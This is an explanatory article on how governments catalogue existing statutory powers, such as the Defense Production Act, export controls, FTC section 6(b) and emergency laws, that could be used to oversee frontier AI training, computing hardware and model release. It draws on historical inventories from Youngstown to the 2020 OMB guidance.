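# Inventories of Existing Legal Powers over AI Training, Computing Hardware and Model Release

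## Statutory powers and what an inventory of them records

Governments hold many legal powers that legislatures wrote for wars, strikes, trade disputes and consumer fraud. Some of these powers could also apply to companies that build artificial intelligence. Depending on the power, a government could make a developer hand over its safety tests, block the release of a model or close the data centre where a model is being trained. The powers are scattered across statutes on defence production, exports, radio and fair trading, and different officials hold them on different conditions. An inventory of powers is a systematic list of the existing powers that could apply to a given subject, along with who holds each one and when they may use it. Officials and lawyers draw up such lists to find out what a government could do without new legislation.

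Controls on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, can apply to three things: training, compute and release. Training produces the model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, which anyone who holds them can copy. Compute means the chips and data centres needed to train and use a model. Release means making a model available to others, by publishing its weights or by offering access as a service. *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a survey that the Institute for Law and AI published in July 2024, makes nearly the same division under the names creation, hardware and proliferation. The division matters because a law often covers one of these but not another. For example, US export rules can block the export of chips but, according to the survey, generally do not cover software that its maker has already published.

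### Why an official must point to a law

A statutory power is permission, given by an act of the legislature to a named official or agency, to order, forbid, inspect or take something. An official can ask a company to stop a training run without such a power, but needs one to order it to stop if it declines.

The leading American case on the point is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. In April 1952, during the Korean War, the steelworkers' union called a nationwide strike for 12:01 a.m. on 9 April. A few hours before the deadline, President Harry Truman ordered his Secretary of Commerce, Charles Sawyer, to seize most of the country's steel mills and keep them running. Sawyer told the companies' presidents to continue managing the mills on behalf of the United States. The companies obeyed under protest and sued. A district court issued an injunction on 30 April, an appeals court suspended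 it the same day, and the Supreme Court ruled against Truman on 2 June, by 6–3 according to Annenberg Classroom.

Justice Hugo Black wrote the opinion of the Court, which FindLaw reproduces along with the concurrences. He reasoned that the president's power to issue the order had to come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution. Two statutes let a president take property, one of them the Defense Production Act of 1950 (DPA), a law for directing industry in the interest of national defence. But the government admitted that it had not met their conditions, and it described the DPA's procedure as "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming for the crisis which was at hand". Congress had also considered a power to seize plants hit by strikes in 1947 and had rejected it. Black found no basis for the order in the Constitution either, even in wartime, and Justice William Douglas wrote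 in his concurrence that "the emergency did not create power".

Of the justices in the majority, only Black and Douglas insisted on specific authority in a statute or the Constitution, as Fisher points out in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer 343 U.S. 579 (1952)*. Justice Robert Jackson sorted presidential acts by their relation to Congress. A president has the most power when acting with Congress's authorisation, is in a "zone of twilight" when Congress is silent, and has the least power when acting against Congress's will. A president without a statute may therefore still win in court. But Jackson added that a seizure under an act of Congress would have "the strongest of presumptions" in its favour, which is a good reason to search the statute book before acting.

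Justice Felix Frankfurter had in effect done that search. An appendix to his opinion tabulates the laws by which Congress had provided for the seizure of factories, transport, communications or storage. Congress had done so at least 16 times since 1916, always limiting when and for how long the power could be used, and often which agency could use it. Frankfurter used this early inventory of powers against the government. Since Congress had granted the power so often and limited it so carefully, its absence in 1952 looked deliberate. A list compiled for an AI emergency could be used against the government in the same way, since a thorough list also shows which powers the legislature chose to withhold.

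The conditions that Truman had not met were triggers, which are the facts, findings or declarations that must exist before an official may use a power. In the statutes Frankfurter listed, the trigger might be a state of war or a factory owner's refusal to meet the government's supply needs. In many current statutes, it is a national emergency, which presidents declare under the National Emergencies Act of 1976.

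Delegation is the formal passing of a power from the president or a minister to the agency that will exercise it. Congress gave the DPA's power to collect information to the president, for example, and an executive order passed it on to the Commerce Department. (American lawyers also speak of delegation when Congress itself hands rule-making to an agency.)

Judicial review, in which a court examines whether an official had the power claimed and used it lawfully, takes time. The mills stayed in government hands for almost eight weeks under an order that turned out to be unlawful, because the appeals court had suspended the injunction. An order against an AI developer could achieve most of its purpose in eight weeks. But a judge could also block it on the first day, and it would stay blocked unless a higher court intervened.

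### Four kinds of action

An official can use a valid power to do one of four things: demand information, compel work or supply, halt an activity, or seize property. *Existing Authorities* includes an example of each.

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, used the Defense Production Act (DPA) to make developers of the largest models report on their training, the security of their weights and the results of adversarial tests. During the COVID-19 pandemic, federal agencies used the same act to compel companies to produce masks and ventilators on the government's timetable. On 26 August 2022, the Commerce Department halted some of the chipmaker Nvidia's sales with a letter immediately requiring a licence to export certain chips to China and Russia. Section 606(c) of the Communications Act of 1934 allows a president who has proclaimed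 a war or national emergency to take control of certain electronic devices, which arguably include the computers in a data centre.

These kinds of power can overlap. *Existing Authorities* discusses whether the government could use the DPA to order a company that fails safety conditions to put other work ahead of its frontier model. Such an order would formally compel work, but in practice it would halt training. The survey calls this an unprecedentedly aggressive use of the DPA and considers it unlikely, since agencies used the power during the pandemic to get things made, not to stop production. An inventory should therefore record both what a statute's wording would permit and how officials have used it.

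### The fields of an entry

A useful entry lets an official who has never read the statute judge quickly whether the power is worth a lawyer's time. The table below fills in ten fields for a simple case, the power of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to demand information under section 6(b) of its founding act. The FTC is the US consumer-protection and competition agency. The details come from the text of section 6(b), published on GovInfo, and from a memo by the FTC (2025) describing its own powers.

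| Field | What it records | FTC Act, section 6(b) |
|---|---|---|
| Provision | The exact section of the law | 15 U.S.C. § 46(b), from an act of 1914 |
| Holder | Who may act, and whether anyone must first delegate the power | The Commission; Congress gave it the power directly |
| Trigger | What must exist beforehand | No emergency, finding or suspicion of wrongdoing |
| Reach | Which people, firms or things the power covers | Persons, partnerships and corporations in or affecting commerce, except banks, savings and loan institutions, federal credit unions, common carriers and most insurance business |
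| Action | What the holder may order | Written reports or answers to specific questions about a firm's business, conduct, practices and management, under oath if the Commission wishes |
| Speed | How soon the order bites | A "reasonable period" that the Commission sets |
| Duration | How long an order lasts, and when the power itself expires | Special or annual reports; no expiry date in the section |
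| Challenge | How the target can contest it | A petition to limit or quash the order; the Commission must go to court to force an answer |
| Past use | When officials have used it, and on whom | Orders to seven companies in September 2025 about chatbots and children |
| Known gaps | What it fails to cover | No power to stop anything; doubtful reach over non-profits; limits on passing on trade secrets |

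An inventory can easily leave out how quickly a power can be used and how long it lasts, because these details rarely appear in the sentence that grants the power. Yet they can determine whether the power is useful. Truman's lawyers knew that the Defense Production Act had a seizure provision, but they thought it too slow for a strike due that night.

The past-use field for section 6(b) records that the FTC has used this power on AI companies. In 2025 it sent orders to Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI for a study with no specific law-enforcement purpose (FTC, 2025). Ortutay (2025), in *FTC launches inquiry into the great teenage chatbot companion problem*, counted six recipients instead of seven because the Commission had addressed Instagram separately from its parent, Meta. An order binds a legal entity, not a brand, so its drafter has to know which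 company in a group holds the documents.

The FTC Act defines a corporation as a body that carries on business for its own profit or that of its members. This leaves a gap for non-profits, and some AI developers have had non-profit parents. The Commission addressed its OpenAI order to OpenAI OpCo, LLC, an operating company, so it did not have to argue that the Act covers a non-profit.

Delay is a larger problem. A company that ignores an order gets a notice of default and thirty days to comply before it owes a penalty for each further day of noncompliance. A determined developer that first petitioned to quash the order might finish a training run before it paid anything. The trade-secret rule also bars the Commission from publishing confidential commercial information, though it may share it with law-enforcement agencies that promise to keep it confidential. It is not clear that a government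 laboratory that tests models would count as such an agency. Even so, *Existing Authorities* identifies section 6(b) as potentially useful for tracking who is building frontier models, because the Commission can require confidential information without alleging wrongdoing.

### Powers on paper, in practice and in court

Two provisions with equally broad wording can differ greatly in what an official could do with them immediately. According to the survey, no president has used Section 606(c), and nobody knows whether a court would let it apply to AI systems. The DPA's power to allocate materials and facilities is only somewhat more usable, since no administration has used it since the end of the Cold War.

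Export controls, by contrast, are what the survey calls "shovel-ready". The Commerce Department already has detailed regulations, a control list of more than 3,000 items, a bureau that handles licences and a routine for sending letters like the one to Nvidia. An agency that must first write regulations normally has to publish a proposal, take comments and answer them. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, another paper from the Institute for Law and AI, puts the time for that process at several months to several years. In urgent cases an agency can skip steps for "good cause", and the Commerce Department waived the usual 30-day wait when it tightened its chip rules in October 2023.

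A power backed by regulations and staff may still fail in court. In the 1990s the government had a working system of export control for encryption software, but courts struck down its ban on publication as a restraint on free speech. A power that judges have upheld is more reliable, but only for roughly the use they upheld and only while the statute lasts. Frankfurter mentions that an appeals court approved the wartime seizure of Montgomery Ward, a retailer, under the War Labor Disputes Act of 1943. Truman could not rely on that ruling during the steel strike, because the act's power to seize plants had ended on 31 December 1946.

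### Old statutes and new technology

Judges also change how they read statutes. In 2010 the Department of Energy, which sets efficiency standards for "small electric motors", issued a rule that counted motors of up to 3 horsepower as small. Manufacturers sued, arguing that motors above 1 horsepower were not small. In 2011 the court upheld the rule under *Chevron* deference, which required courts to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law. It found the statute ambiguous and the department's reading reasonable.

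The Supreme Court ended that doctrine in 2024, in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. A court now decides for itself which reading of a statute is better, and the agency's view counts only as far as the court finds it persuasive. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* illustrates the change with the motor case, and concludes that a similar rule would be harder to defend in court today. Justice Elena Kagan, dissenting in *Loper Bright*, warned that courts would now play a commanding role in deciding which rules constrain AI. The paper says she probably overstated the point, because an agency keeps its discretion where Congress has explicitly told it to define a term. That answer works for a future AI statute but much less well for existing powers, because Congress wrote most of them before frontier models existed.

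A further obstacle is the major questions doctrine, under which courts will not read a statute as giving an agency authority over a matter of great economic or political significance unless Congress has clearly authorised it. The Supreme Court first used the name in *West Virginia v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2022), when it struck down a rule on carbon dioxide from power plants. After *Loper Bright*, an agency can still win by showing that its reading of a statute is the best one, but on a major question a plausible reading may not be enough, because Congress must have authorised the power clearly.

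Supporters say that the doctrine keeps large decisions with elected legislators. Kagan, dissenting again, objected that Congress writes broad language on purpose, knowing that a narrow law would soon be obsolete. Both arguments apply to AI, since the decisions are large and the technology changes quickly. *Legal Considerations* describes a hypothetical statute that lets the Commerce Department define which models need a licence and update the definition regularly. The department starts with a threshold of training compute, then adds a test of capabilities ten years later because a new kind of system reaches the same abilities with far less compute. The paper suggests that a court inclined against regulation might strike down the change, even though Congress had told the department to keep the definition current.

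How vulnerable a power is to legal challenge depends on how an official uses it. A judge is unlikely to see a questionnaire to seven companies as a major question. But if the FTC tried to use its general authority over unfair business practices to create a licensing system for frontier models, a court would probably ask where Congress had clearly authorized it.

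## The United States Senate's 1973 catalogue of emergency laws

Justice Frankfurter's 1952 appendix in the steel case covered only the laws on seizure. In the same case, Justice Jackson mentioned a wider list of ninety-nine separate grants of emergency or wartime power to the executive. The Attorney General had compiled it in 1939 at Congress's request. By the early 1970s, nobody in Washington could say how many such laws were in force. In 1973, a Senate committee counted about 470.

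In 1971, after presidents had sent Americans to fight in Vietnam and Cambodia without a declaration of war, Senator Charles Mathias of Maryland proposed a narrower study of what would happen if Congress ended the national emergency that Truman had declared over Korea in December 1950. As far as anyone knew, it was the only emergency still in effect. The Senate assigned the study to a Special Committee on the Termination of the National Emergency, led by Mathias and Frank Church of Idaho, with four members from each party.

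The staff soon found three more emergencies still in force. Franklin Roosevelt had declared one over the banking crisis of 1933, and Richard Nixon had declared two, over a postal strike in 1970 and over currency and trade in 1971. The committee, by then renamed the Senate Special Committee on National Emergencies and Delegated Emergency Powers (1976), explained in its final report that these mattered because any declaration of emergency, whatever its cause, triggered a large set of laws at once. Nixon's 1971 proclamation was worded so generally that it could have supported the use of a substantial share of those laws, according to the staff's working paper, the Senate Special Committee on the Termination of the National Emergency's *Summary of Emergency Power Statutes* (1973).

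### How the staff made the list

The *Statutes at Large* prints acts in the order Congress passed them, and the United States Code arranges the laws in force by subject. A full search by hand would have meant reading all 86 volumes of the *Statutes at Large*. But the Air Force had put the Code on computer tape, in a system called LITE at a military facility in Colorado. The staff, with help from the Justice Department, the Library of Congress and the General Accounting Office, wrote programs to search the tapes for phrases typical of emergency laws, such as "national emergency", "war", "national defense", "invasion" and "insurrection". The programs printed out several thousand citations.

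Two teams went through the printouts separately, and the staff combined their results into a third list. The teams used a loose rule for inclusion, keeping the provisions "most relevant to war or national emergency" and discarding the trivial or extremely remote ones. The staff then checked the citations by hand against the *Statutes at Large* and the reports of congressional committees to see what Congress had intended. They added laws passed since the 1970 edition of the Code. Finally, they compared the result with three older lists from the Defense Department, the Office of Emergency Planning and the House Judiciary Committee.

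The staff who read the laws by hand caught some that a computer could not have recognized as emergency laws. One section of the criminal code, 18 U.S.C. 1383, was still in force in 1973 and punished anyone who broke the restrictions in a military zone set up under an executive order. Its text did not mention an emergency. The staff learned from the legislative history that Congress had meant it only for the Second World War, when it served as the basis for interning Japanese Americans.

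The committee published the full 607-page catalogue on 19 November 1973 as Senate Report 93-549. The committee's final report counts 470 statutes. The *Summary* gives both "470" and "over 470", and the committee admitted there that it could not be certain it had found every law, so the figure is best read as approximate.

The *Summary* also covers more than presidential emergency powers. It includes laws that apply only in a war declared by Congress, laws on insurrections within a state, and a rule on when Congress must adjourn. The four open proclamations must therefore have activated fewer than 470 provisions, the number Church and Mathias gave in their foreword. The entries vary greatly in importance. One concerned the sale of government employees' household goods, while another let the president order private plants to make necessary products when war was imminent and take over any plant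 whose owner refused.

The staff and the Office of Management and Budget then asked executive agencies and the Senate's standing committees to evaluate the listed statutes. To help them, the *Summary* also sorts the laws by the Senate committee responsible for each. The replies and related material filled three volumes, published in November 1974. During the evaluation, the committee found that many departments had come to rely on emergency laws for day-to-day operations. It had planned to end the old emergencies without exceptions, but agreed to exempt some statutes until Congress could review them.

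### The National Emergencies Act

The committee had considered whether Congress should repeal every emergency law, leave them all dormant until the next crisis, or keep them but regulate how a president activated them. It chose the last option and drafted the bill that became the National Emergencies Act. The Senate passed a version without dissent in October 1974, but the bill died in the House, where the Judiciary Committee was occupied with the impeachment inquiry and the confirmation of a vice president. The House passed a new bill by 388 votes to 5 in September 1975, and President Gerald Ford signed it on 14 September 1976. The powers that presidents held under the old declarations lapsed two years later, which gave agencies time to ask Congress for permanent laws.

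Under the National Emergencies Act, a president starts an emergency by declaring one. A 1974 Senate draft of the act included a test for when a president could do so, but the law as passed has no such test and does not define an emergency.

The president must then name the provisions of law to be used, either in the declaration or in a later executive order. The powers cannot be used until then, according to a White House file on the bill at the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library. Before the act, a single proclamation made all the emergency powers available, and Congress might not learn which ones the president was relying on. Now members of Congress can look up what each named provision permits.

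Under the act, codified at 50 U.S.C. §§ 1601–1651, an emergency ends after a year unless the president renews it, and each house of Congress must meet every six months to consider a vote on ending it. The original text, *Public Law 94-412* (1976), allowed Congress to end an emergency by concurrent resolution, which needs no presidential signature. The Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that Congress could not overturn executive decisions that way, and Congress switched to a joint resolution, which a president can veto.

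That change mattered in February 2019, when President Trump declared an emergency to pay for a wall on the Mexican border after Congress had refused the money. He named 10 U.S.C. 2808, a military construction law. Congress voted to end the emergency, Trump vetoed the resolution, and his opponents fell short of the two-thirds majority needed to override him, as the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, recounts. Congress knew exactly what Trump was doing because he had to name the provision, but this requirement did not enable it to stop him.

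The act has also done little to keep emergencies short. By September 2019 presidents had declared 62 emergencies under it, and 34 were still in effect. The oldest of those dated from the Iranian hostage crisis of 1979.

### The Brennan Center's guide

These figures come from the September 2019 revision of the Brennan Center's *A Guide to Emergency Powers and Their Use* (2018), which listed 136 statutory powers. The Brennan Center for Justice is a law and policy institute at New York University that campaigns for limits on emergency powers. The newest count on its website is 150, of which 137 may become available when a president declares a national emergency and 13 need a declaration by Congress.

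The count fell from 470 to 150 partly because Congress repealed some of the old laws, including 18 U.S.C. 1383, and partly because the two lists follow different rules. The Brennan Center counted only statutory powers that become available when a president or Congress declares a national emergency. It left out presidential directives, agency regulations, and laws on insurrection that do not use the word "emergency". For public health emergencies and natural disasters, it described only the main statutes.

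The researchers arranged the powers by subject, such as public health, and quoted the words that determine when each one becomes available. They also graded each power by how tightly the law restricts a president's use of it. In the 2019 edition, 96 of the 136 powers required only that the president sign the declaration. Twelve carried a minor condition, such as a certificate of necessity from an agency head, whom the president could presumably instruct to sign it. Fifteen had a substantial restriction, such as a requirement that the emergency concern a particular subject or involve the armed forces. The remaining 13 required action by Congress.

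To find out which powers presidents had used, the researchers checked the documents that cite each section in Westlaw, a commercial legal database. They found no recorded use of about 67 per cent of the powers, or some 91 of them. Some of these may have been used without leaving a record. The Senate committee had complained in 1976 that presidents issued some of their most important decisions in forms that no law required them to publish, and a citation search would miss a power used in that way.

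At least four of the powers were plainly obsolete. One dealt with an island in the Panama Canal Zone that the United States no longer controls. Presidents had used six others more than ten times each, most often the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which they have invoked almost every year since 1977.

### The two lists side by side

| Field | Senate *Summary* (1973) | Brennan Center guide |
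|---|---|---|
| Provision | Section of the Code, or public law | Section of the Code |
| Holder | Usually named, but missing from many entries that begin "Relates to" | Usually named in the description |
| Trigger | A short quotation or paraphrase; war, emergency and insurrection all count | The statute's own words, often at length; national emergencies only |
| Action | One sentence, sometimes only the topic | A short description, with the year of enactment |
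| Restrictions on the president | No grading | Four grades |
| Past use | No field; the committee published a separate collection of executive orders | Known uses, with delegations to agencies marked separately |
| Arrangement | By title of the Code, then by Senate committee | By subject; the online version can be searched and sorted |
| Speed, length of an order, means of challenge | No fields | No fields |

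The guide improves on the Senate's catalogue mainly by recording how each power has been used, which lets an official distinguish a power with a long history from one that no court has interpreted. The Senate also sorted its laws by committee, which the guide does not do. That sorting would still help a legislator who wanted to amend a law, because it shows which committee is responsible for it.

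Both lists are limited to emergency powers, so they omit powers that officials hold all the time. For example, neither list's rules would include the Federal Trade Commission's power to demand information from AI developers. The Congressional Research Service's *National Emergency Powers* makes the same distinction between powers that are continuously available to a president and standby powers that stay dormant until an emergency declaration. Someone looking for powers over a model release would have to search both groups.

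### Restraint, readiness and the fear of a menu

Church and Mathias wanted their catalogue to serve two purposes. They hoped to end what they called forty years of emergency rule. But they also thought it "reasonable to have a body of laws in readiness" for a real crisis, and they planned to ask every department which laws might be useful then. The older lists from the Defense Department and the Office of Emergency Planning came from agencies that might have to use the powers themselves.

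The Brennan Center compiled its guide to encourage restraint in the use of emergency powers, and called on Congress to review those powers when it published the first edition. A background memo for a U.S. House (2023) hearing on the National Emergencies Act cites the guide. The guide's effect on presidents is harder to see. *The 911 presidency* (Tau, Kim and Megerian, 2025) reported in June 2025 that Trump was using emergency powers in a way none of his predecessors had. Michigan Public (2025) pointed to his tariffs, the border wall and fossil fuel production, and noted that some courts had found he was exceeding his authority. The 1973 catalogue led to a statute because its compilers sat in the Senate and could write the bill themselves, whereas an outside group has to persuade legislators to do so.

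Another worry is that publishing such a list makes abuse easier, because a president who wants to get around the legislature could use it to find powers. The Brennan Center's grades show which powers need only a signature, and its commentary identifies those the Center considers most open to abuse. Trump declared the border emergency about two months after the guide first appeared. Goitein (2025), in *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule*, describes the declaration as a break with a tradition of self-restraint, since unlawful crossings were near a 40-year low and Trump said, "I didn't need to do this."

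The timing alone does not show that the guide gave anyone the idea, and earlier cases suggest that officials can find old powers without one. In early 1917 a group of senators filibustered a bill to arm American merchant ships. Franklin Roosevelt, then Assistant Secretary of the Navy, found an old statute that allowed the president to arm them without the bill. As president in 1933, he closed the country's banks under the 1917 Trading with the Enemy Act. In 1958 the government paid for marines in Lebanon under a Civil War act passed to let the cavalry buy feed for its horses.

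Legislators and the public have a harder time than the executive branch finding out which emergency powers exist. In 1973 the executive branch had its own lists and plenty of lawyers, while the Senate committee needed an Air Force computer and months of reading to compile its catalogue. In 2019 Congress's own researchers published two lists of declared emergencies that largely replicated a table by the Brennan Center, according to the Federation of American Scientists (2019). Jackson argued in 1952 that when emergency powers rest on statutes, the public can know their extent and limits, and the people affected can learn their rights.

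This reply is persuasive for a list that reports what statutes plainly say. The executive may still gain from such a list, because the Senate committee found that no branch of government had a complete catalogue before 1973. The reply is weaker when a list also proposes a new reading of an old law, such as one that would let an agency halt a training run, because an official might not have thought of that argument alone. But publishing the argument at least gives developers and members of Congress time to prepare an answer before anyone tries it.

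## Agencies listing their own powers: biotechnology in 1986 and AI in 2020

The Senate staff and the Brennan Center found emergency powers by reading statutes as outsiders. A government can also ask agencies to list their own powers. An agency's lawyers know how it has used a statute, what rules it would have to write before using it again, and where courts have ruled against it, but they may also have reasons to overstate or understate a power. The White House has run this kind of exercise for two new technologies, genetic engineering in the 1980s and AI from 2019. The genetic engineering exercise produced a division of work among agencies that outlasted the administration that drew it up. Most agencies never published a response to the AI exercise.

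### Matching products to old laws

By the early 1980s companies were moving genes between organisms to make drugs, crops and useful bacteria. No federal statute dealt with the technique itself. In 1984 one of President Reagan's cabinet councils set up an interagency working group to determine whether existing laws on drugs, food, pesticides and chemicals would be enough.

On 31 December 1984 the group published a 51-page proposal in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal of rules and notices. It contained an index of existing laws that could apply to biotechnology and statements of how agencies meant to use them. The contributors included the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the Department of Agriculture. The group started with the products companies wanted to make and looked for a law that would cover each one, whereas the Senate's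 catalogue had started with emergency powers and collected the laws that granted them.

Officials revised the proposal after public comments, and Reagan approved the new version in June 1986, according to a White House statement at the Reagan Library (1986). The Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology* (1986) appeared in the Federal Register on 26 June. The officials divided products mainly by use, because the older laws already did so. The FDA kept food, drugs and medical devices. It had already approved insulin from engineered bacteria under ordinary drug law in 1982. The EPA took microbes that work as pesticides and many of the other microbes that companies might release outdoors. The Department of Agriculture took veterinary vaccines and organisms that might harm plants. Some products fell to several agencies, and for these the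 officials named a lead agency. For example, a maize plant that makes its own insecticide can concern the Department of Agriculture as a plant, the EPA for the insecticide and the FDA as food.

The working group thought that existing laws would mostly be enough. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which protects people at work, contributed a three-page assessment of its own powers, *Biotechnology* (1986). It concluded that OSHA's general duty clause and existing standards gave the agency an adequate and enforceable basis for protecting workers in biotechnology, and that no new regulation was needed. The general duty clause obliges employers to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm, but the hazards of a new kind of organism may be ones that nobody has recognised yet. OSHA may still have been right, but "our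 powers are sufficient" is an easy answer for an agency to give, because it commits the agency to no further work.

Other agencies had to interpret their laws more broadly. The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 requires manufacturers to notify the EPA before they produce a new chemical substance. The EPA argued that a living microbe is a chemical substance, and that it counts as new if it is "intergeneric", meaning it combines genetic material from organisms in different genera. The framework singled out two classes for review, pathogens and intergeneric organisms. This choice was controversial because an organism outside both classes could escape scrutiny, and in July 1986 representatives of the Ecological Society of America and the American Society for Microbiology criticised the policy. The EPA did not finish its regulations for microbes under the act until 1997, so an index that listed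 the act in 1984 identified the right statute about twelve years before the regulations needed to apply it to microbes were complete.

Fogleman (1987), in *Regulating Science*, pointed to a more general weakness in these laws, which Congress had designed for end products even though much of the worry about biotechnology concerned research. A law on finished drugs or pesticides may give an agency little power over an experiment done years before there is anything to sell. Frontier AI has a similar gap between training and release. An agency whose power begins when a company markets a product might not learn of a dangerous model until its training was over.

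### A frost bacterium under pesticide law

The product that tested the old laws hardest was a bacterium for protecting crops from frost. Some strains of *Pseudomonas syringae*, a bacterium that lives on leaves, carry a protein that helps ice crystals form, so plants with these strains freeze at slightly higher temperatures. Researchers at the University of California removed the gene for the protein and planned to spray the altered "ice-minus" strain on a field so that it would crowd out the natural one.

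The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, was the first body to review a field test. Its committee on gene-splicing approved the university's experiment, opponents sued, and in 1984 a federal judge stopped the test because the NIH had not properly assessed its environmental effects. The NIH's power over researchers came from its grants, so a private company without one could submit its plans voluntarily but did not have to. Advanced Genetic Sciences, a California company, wanted to run essentially the same experiment.

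That left pesticide law, which did bind private companies. The Federal Insecticide, Fungicide, and Rodenticide Act defines a pesticide as a substance intended to prevent, destroy, repel or mitigate a pest. Frost is not a pest, but the act allows the EPA's head to declare a microbe to be one, and the natural strain damages crops by helping ice to form. On this reading, the altered bacterium was a pesticide because it displaced a pest, even though it did so without poisoning it.

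The act's definition of a pesticide could be stretched to cover engineered microbes, but the EPA's permit rules suited them poorly. The rules presumed that a test on fewer than ten acres needed no experimental permit. That makes sense for a chemical, because a small plot receives a small dose, but bacteria can multiply and spread beyond the plot. In October 1984 the EPA changed its policy and told companies to notify it before even small outdoor tests of engineered microbial pesticides, so that it could decide whether to require a permit.

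The EPA approved the company's test in late 1985, then suspended the permit and fined the company after learning that it had already injected the bacteria into trees on its roof without permission. The company finally sprayed a strawberry plot in April 1987. The old law therefore let the EPA demand data, withhold permission and punish a breach, but only after officials had adopted an odd definition and rewritten a threshold. They had years to do this while the company waited. An AI developer who needs no permit to begin training would have no comparable reason to wait.

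Training-compute thresholds in AI policy resemble the ten-acre rule because both use size as a proxy for danger.

### The 2017 update

The framework needed updating as products changed, and in July 2015 the Obama administration told the EPA, the FDA and the Department of Agriculture to do it. The White House published a proposal with three tasks: clarifying who was responsible for what, writing a long-term strategy, and commissioning experts to study future products. The aims were to increase public confidence and prevent unnecessary barriers to innovation.

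The final update came out in January 2017. It listed each agency's responsibilities by type of product and used hypothetical products to show which offices a developer would have to approach. It gave no agency any new power, but the agencies still had to explain, thirty years on, what a developer could not easily work out from the 1986 text. An inventory of this kind goes out of date when the products change, even if Congress does not change the statutes.

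### What the budget office asked about AI

President Trump signed Executive Order 13859, on American leadership in AI, on 11 February 2019. It required regulatory agencies to review their authorities relevant to AI applications and send plans to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agencies' spending and rules. The OMB first had to write guidance for the agencies, which took 21 months instead of the 180 days the order allowed.

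The guidance is memorandum M-21-06, which the office's director, Russell Vought, signed on 17 November 2020. In *Guidance for Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Applications*, Vought (2020) told agencies to avoid actions that "needlessly hamper AI innovation and growth" and to consider whether a new rule was necessary. He also encouraged them to use any existing power to grant waivers, exemptions and pilot programmes. The plans were meant to show how each agency would act consistently with this policy, and finding powers over AI companies was a by-product of writing them.

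A template at the back of the memorandum has five parts. An agency had to list and describe:

1. any statutes that direct or authorise it to issue regulations specifically on the development and use of AI applications;
2. its active, OMB-approved collections of information that relate directly to AI applications in the private sector, with any legal limits on using or sharing what it collects;
3. the AI applications that fall within its regulatory authority;
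4. existing processes, policies or regulations that inhibit the development or sale of AI applications;
5. any regulatory action on AI that it plans or is considering, with an account of how it has weighed the memorandum's principles.

Agencies were to draw on consultation with stakeholders for the third and fourth answers. The form has two columns for statutes, one for the name and one for a brief description. It has no place to record what triggers a power, how quickly an order can be issued or how the power has been used, so an official reading even a conscientious answer would still have most of the legal work to do.

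The form was also narrower than the order. Trump's order covered authorities *relevant to* AI applications, which would include a general law on product safety or fraud. The form covers only statutes that authorize regulations *specifically* on AI, and Congress had passed few of those by 2020. It also covers only the power to issue regulations, so an agency could correctly leave out powers it can use without writing a new rule, such as inspecting a site, seizing a product or ordering a recall.

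Vought's guidance also excluded the government's own use of AI and covered only "narrow" AI, which learns to do specialised tasks in a particular domain. Frontier models are general-purpose and fall outside that description, so an agency could have completed the form in good faith without considering the systems that now cause most concern.

### The answers

Plans were due on 17 May 2021, and agencies had to post them online as well as send them to the OMB. *Implementation Challenges to Three Pillars of America's AI Strategy* (2022), by Christie Lawrence, Isaac Cui and Daniel Ho of Stanford University, examined 41 agencies and found plans from five. It reports that the other 36, or 88 per cent, failed to provide one. The study relied on what agencies had made public, so some may have sent the OMB a plan without posting it. People outside the government still could not have used those plans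 to learn which powers existed.

The Department of Energy's *M-21-06* (2021), a web page dated three months after the deadline, is a single sentence in which the department reports that it "has no information in response". This may be strictly accurate, because the department may have had no statute authorising regulations specifically on AI. But the department holds emergency powers over electricity supply, on which every data centre depends, and an official relying on its answer would not learn of them.

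The Department of Health and Human Services, which includes the FDA, gave by far the fullest answer, listing eleven statutes. It said that nine authorise it to regulate AI directly and two indirectly. The nine include five laws against discrimination, among them Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, as well as laws on medical devices, mammography and health records. Congress wrote none of these about AI. The department quoted Vought's question, which included the word "specifically", but left that word out when describing its own list. It had in effect answered the broader question in Trump's order, which is why its list is useful.

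The link to AI is usually clear. A hospital that receives federal money may not discriminate by race, including through the software it uses. The FDA regulates software that its maker intends for diagnosing or treating disease, and the department gave examples such as programs that detect wrist fractures, warn of strokes or find signs of diabetic eye disease. Because this authority depends on intended use, a developer that sells a general-purpose model without promoting it for medicine may stay outside it, even if patients and doctors often ask the model medical questions.

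The department's claim about health records goes further than its own description supports. It wrote that it can regulate an AI application to the extent that the application is involved in exchanging or using health information. The powers it cited let an office adopt standards for electronic health records and run a voluntary certification programme, but neither obviously lets the department order an AI developer to do anything.

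In the second and longest part of its answer, the department listed 29 existing FDA collections of information, from applications to sell a device to reports of injuries. Nearly every entry ends with the same statement, that some devices may incorporate AI and that the information might therefore relate to it. The most forceful powers in the document appear among these formulaic entries. One entry describes the FDA's authority to detain a suspect device during an inspection and to ban a device that poses an unreasonable and substantial risk. Another concerns mandatory recalls. These powers appear because detentions, bans and recalls generate paperwork, which the template had agencies list. An official who read only the list of statutes would not learn that the FDA can take an AI medical device off the market.

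### Why most agencies did not answer

Several explanations are plausible, and the evidence for them differs a good deal.

Vought's memorandum gave agencies a deadline, an email address and a place to post their plans, but set no penalty for ignoring them. It is unclear whether a penalty would have produced better answers, and the timing may have mattered more. Trump had lost the election two weeks before Vought signed, so the plans fell due under President Biden. Biden left Executive Order 13859 in force, but on his first day he revoked a separate order that had created the agency guidance web pages where Vought wanted the plans posted. Agencies could reasonably have concluded that no senior official was waiting for their answers.

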